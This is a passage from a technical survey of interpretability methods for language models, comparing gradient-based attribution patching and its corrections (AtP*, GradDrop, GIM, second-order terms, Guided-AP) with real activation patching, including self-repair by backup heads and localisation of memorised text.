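The lack of a consistent gain in accuracy is understandable. Averaging was exact in the quadratic example because it followed the same path as the patch. EAP-IG blends whole prompts, which changes every activation in the model at once, whereas a real patch changes only one edge. Hanna and colleagues also tested a slower variant by Marks and colleagues that blends activations one layer at a time, and its circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's.

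Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs worked almost as well as EAP-IG, which did better only on subject–verb agreement. Averaging takes two backward passes instead of five and gives exactly 1.5 for the quadratic example. EAP-IG has become the more common choice, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for a large-scale comparison of circuits because it can score all components at once.

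## When is the gradient estimate of a patch wrong, and can it be repaired?

The most damaging errors in attribution patching (AtP) are near-zero scores for components that matter. Kramár and colleagues looked for such errors in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes: saturated attention and effects that cancel each other out.

### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position by multiplying a query vector, from the position where it is working, with a key vector from the position it might attend to. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. With only two positions, the weight on the first depends on the gap x between the two scores:

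weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the gap is +6 in the clean run and patching one key changes it to −6. The attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995, so the head switches almost completely from one token to the other. The slope at +6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for a change of −12 is a drop of about 0.03, which is more than 30 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B on a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for the country. Many keys and queries ranked high by real patching but low by AtP, and patching them often changed the attention weights a lot. These errors matter for locating tokens because keys and queries determine which tokens a head reads. In the IOI circuit, for example, the heads at "to" copy "Mary" because earlier heads reduce their attention to "John".

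The repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

repaired score = sum over positions of (new weight − old weight) × slope of the metric with respect to that weight

If the metric rises by 4 per unit of weight on the first token and doesn't depend on the second, the repaired score is −3.98, while ordinary AtP gives −0.12. The repair doesn't correct errors caused by curvature after the softmax.

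To repair queries, the program only has to combine the clean keys with the other run's queries. Keys are harder to repair, because replacing them one at a time and recomputing every attention weight takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when a single score changes, the other weights keep their proportions to each other, so one number determines all the new weights. With this shortcut, repairing all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

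### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read it. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If AtP gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it calculates 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is a tenth of the true total.

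Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This disrupts any cancellation that depends on the layer. GradDrop then sums the absolute values of the resulting scores and divides by the number of layers minus one.

In a 12-layer model, suppose the component above is in layer 1 and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 8. Dropping layer 8 gives a score of 10. Dropping layer 1 removes the component's output and gives 0. Dropping any of the other ten layers leaves the score at 0.1. The scores add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component is no longer hidden. GradDrop discards signs, so its score doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts the answer.

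On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that AtP had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect with heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. It is less useful for averages over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a measurable effect on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend combining GradDrop with the softmax repair, a method they call AtP*, for a single pair of prompts. For larger sets, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

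### Bounding what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues judge each method by the total compute it takes to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them with real patches. By this measure AtP* did better than AtP on single prompt pairs, and it missed only a small minority of the important components. But a researcher who stops after patching the thousand components with the largest estimated effects can't tell whether an important one is ranked lower.

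To bound this risk, they patch random subsets of components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the components' effects are roughly additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect.

A statistical test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of at least θ, rather than an effect of zero as in the usual test. The smallest θ that can be ruled out for every component below the cutoff is an upper confidence bound on the largest effect that AtP* missed. Kramár and colleagues calculated this bound for all components outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%.

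The bound is reliable only to the extent that the components' effects add up. If each component enters a subset with probability p, its estimate is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all other components. A smaller p reduces this error, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, so the test needs more runs.

### Attention scores that compensate for each other

Sometimes the gradient correctly estimates the effect of a single patch, but the single patch is misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example of an attention head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If either of the first two scores is removed, softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1. If both are removed, all the attention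 goes to the third position and the output falls to 0.

The gradient with respect to a score has the same blind spot. Let aⱼ be the score at position j, sⱼ its attention weight and gⱼ the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first position, the second position's term is zero because their slopes are equal, and the third position's term is zero because its weight is zero. Edin and colleagues prove that a score's gradient shrinks towards zero whenever all the positions with appreciable weight influence the output equally. They call this attention self-repair. They counted between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset, though these counts also depend on the cutoffs they chose. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing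 each one alone.

AtP* doesn't solve this problem. Its softmax repair would also give zero here, since the weight that one position loses goes to another with the same slope. Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate the effect of changing all the interacting scores together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It flattens the attention weights by dividing all scores by 2 before it computes the slopes of the softmax. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, the weight on the third position rises from 0.001 to 0.024, so the gradient of the first score is no longer almost zero.
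- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, removing one component makes the others larger, which hides part of its effect.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which the input X is 3, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the product of query and key is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full change once through the query and once through the key. Halving gives the right answer when X is set to zero, but not when X changes only slightly. If X falls from 3 to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the ordinary gradient predicts 36 and the halved gradient predicts 18. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse, but the reason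 they give is that a component may influence the query more than the key.

They also accept that the joint effect is the right target only when an intervention would change all the interacting scores. GIM assumes that this always happens. If a patch changes just one of two redundant scores, GIM's estimate will include an effect that the patch doesn't have. This probably explains why GIM does well at finding circuits (covered later with the benchmarks) but poorly at predicting the effects of single patches. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with AtP on attention heads in 13 model-task combinations, and GIM was significantly worse in 12.

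Two other methods modify edge or component scores to make circuits more faithful. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes relevance patching (RelP) as replacing the gradient in the AtP formula with propagation coefficients. EAP-GP is a variant of edge attribution patching meant to reduce the effects of saturation.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the original goal of estimating one patch at a time. They restore the quadratic term that AtP drops from the Taylor expansion:

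corrected estimate = AtP estimate + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The remaining error is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the second derivatives change along the patch.

For the metric M(a) = 3a − 0.5a² from the discussion of AtP, the second derivative is −1 everywhere, so the quadratic term is −0.5 for a step of 1 in either direction. Adding it changes AtP's two estimates from 2 to 1.5 and from −1 to −1.5. Both are now exact, because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms.

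The program can compute the quadratic term without building H. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ then gives the quadratic term. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for AtP.

The same term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

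R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |AtP estimate|

In the example, R is 0.25 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. A value near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate, so a higher "reliability score" indicates a less reliable estimate.

The correction is less successful on saturated attention. For the score gap that goes from +6 to −6, the quadratic term of −0.18 changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21, still far from the true −0.995. However, R is about 6, so the problem is detectable. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into equal steps and calculates a new slope and second derivative at the start of each. With five steps, it gives −0.991. Its maximum error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

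The one-step correction can also make an estimate worse. If the gap goes from +2 to −10, the weight falls by 0.88. AtP predicts a fall of 1.26 and the one-step correction predicts 7.0, although a weight between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. The correction assumes that the curve keeps bending as sharply as it does at the starting point, but the curve soon flattens out.

### How much the correction helps

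Zhang and Wang tested these estimates on models with up to nine billion parameters. They changed one token at random in factual prompts and in the Greater-Than task, and swapped names in IOI. Their main error measure is the mean absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. The table shows most of their results, in percent. "Per-head IG" averages the gradient over ten points as one head's activation moves from its original to its patched value.

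| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Per-head IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
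| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

The one-step correction reduced the error in every case except IOI on Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang attribute this increase to patches that were too large for a single step, and using five steps brought the error slightly below AtP's. The five-step correction worked very well on IOI in several other models. On factual prompts, every method left an error of more than 30%.

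Those large remaining errors are odd because, by completeness, per-head IG should converge to the exact effect of the patch as the number of points increases. But on Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Something other than the approximation therefore seems to contribute to the reported errors, so the figures for factual prompts may understate how well the corrections work.

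The median error is much smaller across all heads than across the top five. In GPT-2 Small, the one-step correction reduced it from 5.1% to 1.3%. For residual-stream states, where AtP is least accurate, the correction reduced the median error from 42% to 14%.

An error in the gradient estimate can make a search miss an important head. In GPT-2 Small, real patching on IOI gave head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. AtP estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and R was 1.32. But AtP had found 19 of the top 20 heads without any correction, and the correlation between the full rankings hardly changed. The correction therefore mostly helps to decide which heads near the cutoff belong on the list.

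Among 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on the reliability score R caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score distinguished good estimates from bad ones much better among components with larger effects. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components, but computing R already requires the quadratic term, so adding that term to every estimate would take almost no extra computation. R may be more useful for choosing which components to actually patch.

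The correction is only practical if it handles all components together. A real patch takes one forward pass, so correcting each head separately, with two backward passes per head, would take more compute than measuring the effect directly. Zhang and Wang describe a version that changes all components at once, computes a single Hessian-vector product, and reads off each component's share. This is fast, but it also includes interactions between components that a single patch doesn't involve. Take the AND gate xy with both inputs at 1. Patching x to 0 has an effect of −1, and AtP gets this right. If the same Hessian-vector product also changes y to 0, the correction for x is +0.5, which moves the estimate from the correct −1 to −0.5.

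### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, rather than from the component's own activation function. They compared the metric's curvature with respect to a neuron's input, calculated through the whole network, with the curvature of the activation function alone. In three model families, the whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. When they used the activation function's curvature to correct AtP, the error exceeded 750%, much worse than without the correction.

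The conclusion must be right for attention-head outputs and residual-stream states, because these have no activation function of their own between the patched value and the rest of the network. Later layers also seem easier to approximate in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang's estimate of L, which governs the size of the remainder, fell from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for those in the last, which has little of the network after it. Gemma-2-2B showed no such clear trend.

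Results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that most of AtP's error on neurons arises in the activation function. They point out that patching a neuron before its activation function is equivalent to patching it afterward. Yet in Pythia-410M, AtP's median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it.

The local correction may perform poorly because Zhang and Wang's formula for it omits the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the activation function's second derivative should be multiplied by this slope, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron. Scoring neurons after their activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did, avoids most of the error without second derivatives.

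Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP* also has limitations. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.4% for AtP, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for their own correction. But they measured the outputs of heads, whereas the softmax repair in AtP* is for keys and queries, so the results don't show how well their correction would find the keys and queries that saturation hides. They also had to write their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original.

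### Learning the error from a few real patches

Patching a component measures its actual effect, which also shows the error in AtP's estimate. In October 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposed using these errors to correct the estimates for unpatched components. The method, Guided-AP, has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts.

On a single prompt, most components' errors tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their AtP scores, patches a small random sample from each group, and adds the median error to every unpatched component's score. If the errors in a sample are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 4, the correction is 0.2, whereas the mean would be 0.96 because of one outlier. The median beat the mean in all nine experiments. Guided-AP uses the rest of its budget to patch the components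 with the largest AtP scores.

With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error on neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual prompts, compared with spending the same time patching only the components with the largest scores. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. When the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest scores instead of from a random sample, the error rose in eight of nine experiments, because those components are not typical of the rest.

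Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, so Guided-AP offers little to someone who only wants to find the largest effects. It is more useful for estimating the sizes of thousands of smaller ones.

The version for many prompts assumes that a component's error is similar across prompts. It measures the error on a set of calibration prompts and adds the average to that component's mean AtP score on new prompts. For factual prompts, this reduced the error of the mean effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any patches on the new prompts. Where the correction helps, the calibration saves compute overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

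On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. A likely reason is that the researchers chose which components to patch on each calibration prompt by the size of their AtP scores. If a component's error differs when its score is large, a correction learned from those prompts will be wrong for the others. It would be sensible to check a learned correction against a few additional, randomly chosen patches before applying it to thousands of prompts.

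### Models where the estimate failed

AtP can also fail so broadly that its rankings are useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, the robot-control study, found that AtP's correlation with real patching was only 0.089 in π0.5 but 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, using the same instructions, perturbations and metric for both models. The models differ in how instructions reach the part that generates movements, but also in other ways, so the study can't determine what caused the gap.

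AtP failed most severely in π0.5 when the researchers reversed directions such as "left" and "right" in the instructions. In four layers, it predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't account for the whole problem. The experiment patched the attention output of entire layers, which is a large change for a linear estimate. Its metric was also a squared error, which is nonlinear even if the predicted movement changes linearly. But both conditions also applied to GR00T N1.7.

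*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports negative correlations in a much simpler setting. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to check sequences of nested brackets, five times with different random seeds. For ten components of each model, McCann compared AtP's prediction with the actual change in the loss after replacing the component's activation with its average. The five correlations were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585.

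With ten components, a correlation has to be about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results are therefore good evidence that AtP was unreliable, but weak evidence that its scores were systematically backwards. On Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05 and AtP's predictions were 10 to 100 times too small, but this test included only six components.

McCann's explanation is that the gradient of the loss becomes small and noisy once training has converged. This is to be expected for an average loss. Scaling a component's output slightly is the same as scaling its output weights, and at a minimum of the training loss, no small change to the weights alters the average loss. The product of gradient and activation must therefore average about zero over the training data, even for a component that is essential to the model. The argument doesn't apply to the logit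 difference on a chosen set of prompts, because training doesn't minimise that quantity. This is another reason to prefer the logit difference to the loss as a metric for AtP.

Integrated gradients with 32 points per component gave correlations with the real patch effects above 0.9995 on the bracket models and 0.98 on Pythia-70m. McCann recommends it as the default and acknowledges that completeness guarantees the near-perfect fit. For ten components, the method takes 320 gradient evaluations, while ten real patches would give the exact effects.

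## Why can the two approaches name different tokens?

Some disagreements between gradient scores and interventions come from estimation errors, such as those caused by saturation. Others would remain even if every score were exact, because the two methods can compare different situations.

### Different comparisons

The AND and OR gates from the discussion of noising and denoising are a simple case. The inputs a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. AND is ab, and OR is a + b − ab. The table shows how much of the output each method attributes to a.

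| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Noising a | 1 | 0 |
| AtP with the clean run's gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Denoising a | 0 | 1 |
| AtP with the corrupted run's gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients (IG), from corrupted to clean | 1/2 | 1/2 |

AtP again matches every single-input patch, but IG moves both inputs together. At fraction α of the path, the slope with respect to a is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both average 1/2. IG's scores must add up to 1 and the two inputs have interchangeable roles, so each input must score 1/2, and the scores cannot distinguish AND from OR.

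If a prompt states a fact twice and either mention is enough, deleting one has no effect, while adding one to a prompt that has neither has the full effect. Dividing the credit gives each mention half. All three results are correct. IG scores will disagree with the results of deleting one mention at a time, but deletion and addition also disagree with each other, and neither uses a gradient.

Noising and denoising can differ almost as much in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three different names in each corrupted prompt. Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), one of the heads that copy the answer, had an effect of 2.575 when they denoised it and 0.294 when they noised it. It ranked first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. They call the difference an interaction:

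noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It is −2.281 for L9H9, +1 for the AND gate and −1 for the OR gate. For the two gates, the IG score is the denoising effect plus half the interaction.

Over all heads in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three different names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three different names was 0.15. A gradient method that reproduced noising perfectly would therefore appear very inaccurate when tested against denoising in that setting. A study that reports a disagreement between gradients and patching should state which run supplied the gradient and which run the patch modified.

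The replacement value matters as well as the direction. Take the function ReLU(x − 2), which is 0 up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 1. At x = 1 with a baseline of 0, the gradient and the IG score are both 0, but changing x to 3 raises the output by 1. Pramanik and colleagues warn that, in language models, IG can underrate a token if the path from baseline to input stays in a flat region or passes just beside the region where the output changes, even though a modest change to the token in another direction would change the prediction. A score of 0 is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but it doesn't show what would happen if another word replaced the token.

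The number of positions patched can also change the result. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that patching the attention output of layer 18 at the final position had no visible effect. When the researchers patched all 34 positions at once, the layer became a major contributor, on average over 160 pairs of prompts. They suggest that the layer makes small contributions at several positions, each too weak to notice alone. Positions that depend on each other, like the inputs of a gate, could produce the same pattern. In either case, a search that patches one position at a time would miss this layer, while a gradient score summed over positions might include it.

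### Local sensitivity and information flow

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, compared it with IG in an appendix. For a handful of facts about people, a company and a brand, they computed IG with 50 steps for each hidden state and each feed-forward and attention output, then plotted the norm of the result at every layer and token position. In the causal traces of the same facts, feed-forward effects were strongest in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The IG maps were scattered, and neither that token nor those layers stood out. Meng and colleagues concluded that IG is very sensitive to local features but does not reveal the larger pattern.

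This comparison relies on inspecting examples by eye and does not measure agreement. The gradient norm also discards the sign of a token's effect, whereas causal tracing measures only the net effect.

Completeness implies that the two methods can agree exactly. If IG follows one hidden state from its noised value to its clean value while the subject's embeddings stay noised, its signed scores must add up to the change in output that causal tracing measures for that state. Apart from numerical error, the scattered maps must therefore come from differences in the set-up, such as the norm, the baseline or the run in which the researchers took the gradients, so they are poor evidence that gradients cannot reveal the pattern.

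Some of the scatter in gradient scores may be correct. Causal tracing adds noise only to the subject, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the embedding of "downtown" is the same in the clean and noised runs. Restoring it changes nothing, although the model needs that word to know that the answer is a city. The state at "downtown" in a later layer can get credit only for what it has picked up from the subject, whereas a gradient method can give "downtown" a high score for its own meaning.

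In one trace that Meng and colleagues published, the model had to name a musician's instrument, and no group of feed-forward layers within the subject's name was decisive. The model seemed to guess the piano mainly from the word "performing". To test that explanation, a researcher would have to change "performing" itself. Meng and colleagues did try adding noise to one more token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the model losing part of the relation between subject and answer, but the last subject token remained the most important.

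Interventions are better for studying how information travels. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Blocking attention in the same way produced no such difference between layers. This is good evidence that the early states affect the answer through the feed-forward blocks above them. A single map of gradient scores cannot show this, because each gradient combines all the routes from a state to the output. A researcher could block the gradient along chosen routes, as GradDrop does, but this would approximate the same intervention.

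### When another head takes over

A third kind of disagreement arises when the model compensates for an intervention. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the answer, which they call name movers. They also found backup name movers, which do not normally copy the answer but take over when a researcher disables the regular ones.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. Removing the three main name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

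The two negative heads, which normally make the right name less likely, also compensate when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that they attend less to the right name and so suppress it less, while backup heads attend more to it and increase its logit.

A small example shows why a gradient can flag a head whose removal hardly matters. Let h be the contribution of a name mover, normally 1, and let a backup contribute 0.9(1 − h)². The metric is

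F = h + 0.9(1 − h)²

Removing the name mover changes h from 1 to 0 but lowers F only from 1 to 0.9. The backup barely responds to a very small change in h, so the slope at h = 1 is exactly 1 and AtP predicts that F will fall by 1. Nanda observed something similar for name movers in GPT-2 Small and suggested that this is in some ways an advantage of AtP, since it draws attention to a redundant head.

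This feature is unreliable, though. IG along the same path gives the true loss of 0.1, and so does AtP with Zhang and Wang's second-order correction. A method that predicts the patch's effect more accurately therefore flags the head less. If the backup instead contributed 0.9(1 − h), its response would be proportional to the drop in h, and even the plain gradient would predict a loss of only 0.1. Nanda also warns that the linear estimate may have the wrong sign when the response is strongly nonlinear.

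Gradients do not find the backups very well either. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three quantities could distinguish them. To find the backups, their method measures each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed.

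They used AUROC (0.5 is guessing) to test how well different scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 heads. In the intact model, single ablations reached 0.603, AtP 0.650 and EAP-IG 0.581. Their own method reached 0.941, and a version of AtP* that also compared the two conditions reached 0.938. The low AUROCs therefore came from looking only at the intact model, not from using gradients. When they removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, their method's AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

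The list of eight backups is open to question. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were active. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, behaved as expected, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were inactive. The mismatch may have arisen because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effect on the logits, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect.

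### How much of the effect disappears

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation outside IOI. When they removed one attention layer from a language model during factual recall, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Nanda had suspected that dropout was why GPT-2 learned its backups. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the original effect for patching to detect.

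In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to that logit. If the replacement removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

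On average, the model partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of repair varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't use an average repair rate of, say, 70% to correct the patching result for a particular prompt.

Some of this repair comes from normalisation rather than a backup, because normalisation enlarges the other components' contributions when one is removed. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this accounts for about 30% of the effect. They recommend either freezing the normalisation during the experiment or avoiding replacement with zeros, which changes the vector's length the most. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation in IOI, the backups became easier to identify, with an AUROC of 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain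 the backups in that task.

Erasure, where a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output, can also make the two approaches disagree. Suppose an early head adds 1 to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. If the neuron's response is proportional to the head's output, the gradient also predicts a fall of 0.3, so the gradient and the patch agree, and both differ from the head's direct effect of 1. The two approaches disagree when this self-repair is nonlinear.

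### Which score to use for a redundant head

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant or important if the model fully compensates when it is removed. The answer depends on what the score is for. Someone who plans to remove only that head should use the noising result, because it measures the damage that removal would actually cause. In the example above, AtP would overestimate that damage by a factor of ten.

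An explanation of how the model normally arrives at "Mary" should include the name movers, because they supply much of the answer when there is no intervention. A low noising score is misleading for this purpose. A high gradient score is a useful hint, but the direct effect and the denoising effect are better evidence. L9H9's denoising effect of 2.575 is enough to identify it clearly without a gradient.

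Scores for single heads are not enough to make sure a model can no longer do something; a researcher has to remove the main heads and the backups together. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports an extreme case in four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Some heads had large gradients but seemed unimportant, because removing one lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The heads with large gradients did matter as a group, but ablating them one at a time did not show this.

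Ye's other results are less favourable to gradients. On a sequence-reversal task, removing heads with small gradients but large measured effects lowered accuracy by 36.4 points, compared with 10.1 points for heads with large gradients but small measured effects. Ye used the size of the gradient with respect to each component's weights, not AtP, so these figures don't show how well AtP would have done.

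Partial repair may not matter much for circuit searches. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they still rank at the top even if their measured effects shrink. A search is more likely to misclassify components near the cutoff.

Self-repair between heads also doesn't necessarily change which token looks important. In IOI, the name movers and their backups both work at the final "to" and copy the name from "Mary", so the answer comes from the same position whichever head copies it. The token ranking can be wrong when the same information is available at two positions. In the attention example from Edin and colleagues, the two approaches agree, but both miss the tokens.

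### Gradients and patches on memorised text

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, 2024) used gradients, token replacement and activation patching on the same model, GPT-Neo 125M. They collected 442 paragraphs that the model had memorised from its training data, meaning that it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They then replaced each of the first 50 tokens, one at a time, with a random token. In a newsletter advertisement, replacing the word "email" made the model depart from the memorised text 45 tokens earlier, even though "email" came about 20 tokens before the start of the model's continuation.

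Gradients identified some of the same words. In the second layer, Stoehr and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient of each head's value vector, the vector from which attention copies information. For head 2, the gradient was large at "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". For most of the other heads, it was larger at tokens such as "." and "of", so the agreement depends on the head. They chose head 2 because gradients with respect to the model's weights had already identified it, but a score summed over all heads might have ranked the words differently.

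Head 2 also attends mostly to rare tokens. Across the paragraphs, its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. Its gradients may therefore mark rare words in general, and rare words are often the ones that identify a memorised paragraph.

Stoehr and colleagues then patched activations in 50 paragraphs, at the token whose replacement had changed the continuation most. They patched in both directions between the original and altered paragraphs, and measured the change in the loss on the first output token that the replacement had affected. Because they had already chosen the position by replacing tokens, this experiment could identify different components from the earlier one, but not a different token.

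The study's conclusions about components are inconsistent. It reports in one place that patching pointed to different components from the gradients, and in another that different methods pointed to similar ones. The gradient results also differed from each other. At the replaced tokens, the gradients were large for keys and queries in layer 2, whereas the earlier gradient analysis had emphasised the value vectors of head 2 in layer 1. The metrics differed too, since the earlier gradients were computed for the average loss over 50 output tokens and the effects of patching were measured on the loss for one. The study is therefore moderate evidence that gradients and interventions can agree on influential tokens, but it can't show why they differed on components.

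The gradients were useful for choosing which weights to train. Stoehr and colleagues tried to make the model forget memorised paragraphs while leaving its other continuations unchanged. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this objective worked better than training all of them, while training a random 0.1% failed. Local sensitivity is the right measure here because training changes the weights in small steps that follow the gradient. But the result doesn't show that the model stores the paragraphs in those weights.

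## Where does a two-step inference happen inside a single forward pass?

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first infer that the state is Texas, or it may simply have learned to associate Dallas and state capitals with Austin. Researchers call this kind of prompt a two-hop question and the unwritten middle answer, Texas, the bridge entity.

Finding Texas in the model's activations shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher can replace the activation at one position and layer with the matching activation from a prompt about Oakland, and check whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". But the copied activation might contain the answer, Sacramento, rather than California. To distinguish these cases, the researcher can copy the activation from a prompt that asks something else about California,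 such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". The model should then still say "Sacramento" if the activation contains California, but "Los Angeles" if it contains the answer to the other prompt.

Word order also matters. The phrase "the capital of the state containing" comes before "Dallas", so the architecture allows the model to take both steps at the "Dallas" position.

### Reading the bridge entity and moving it back

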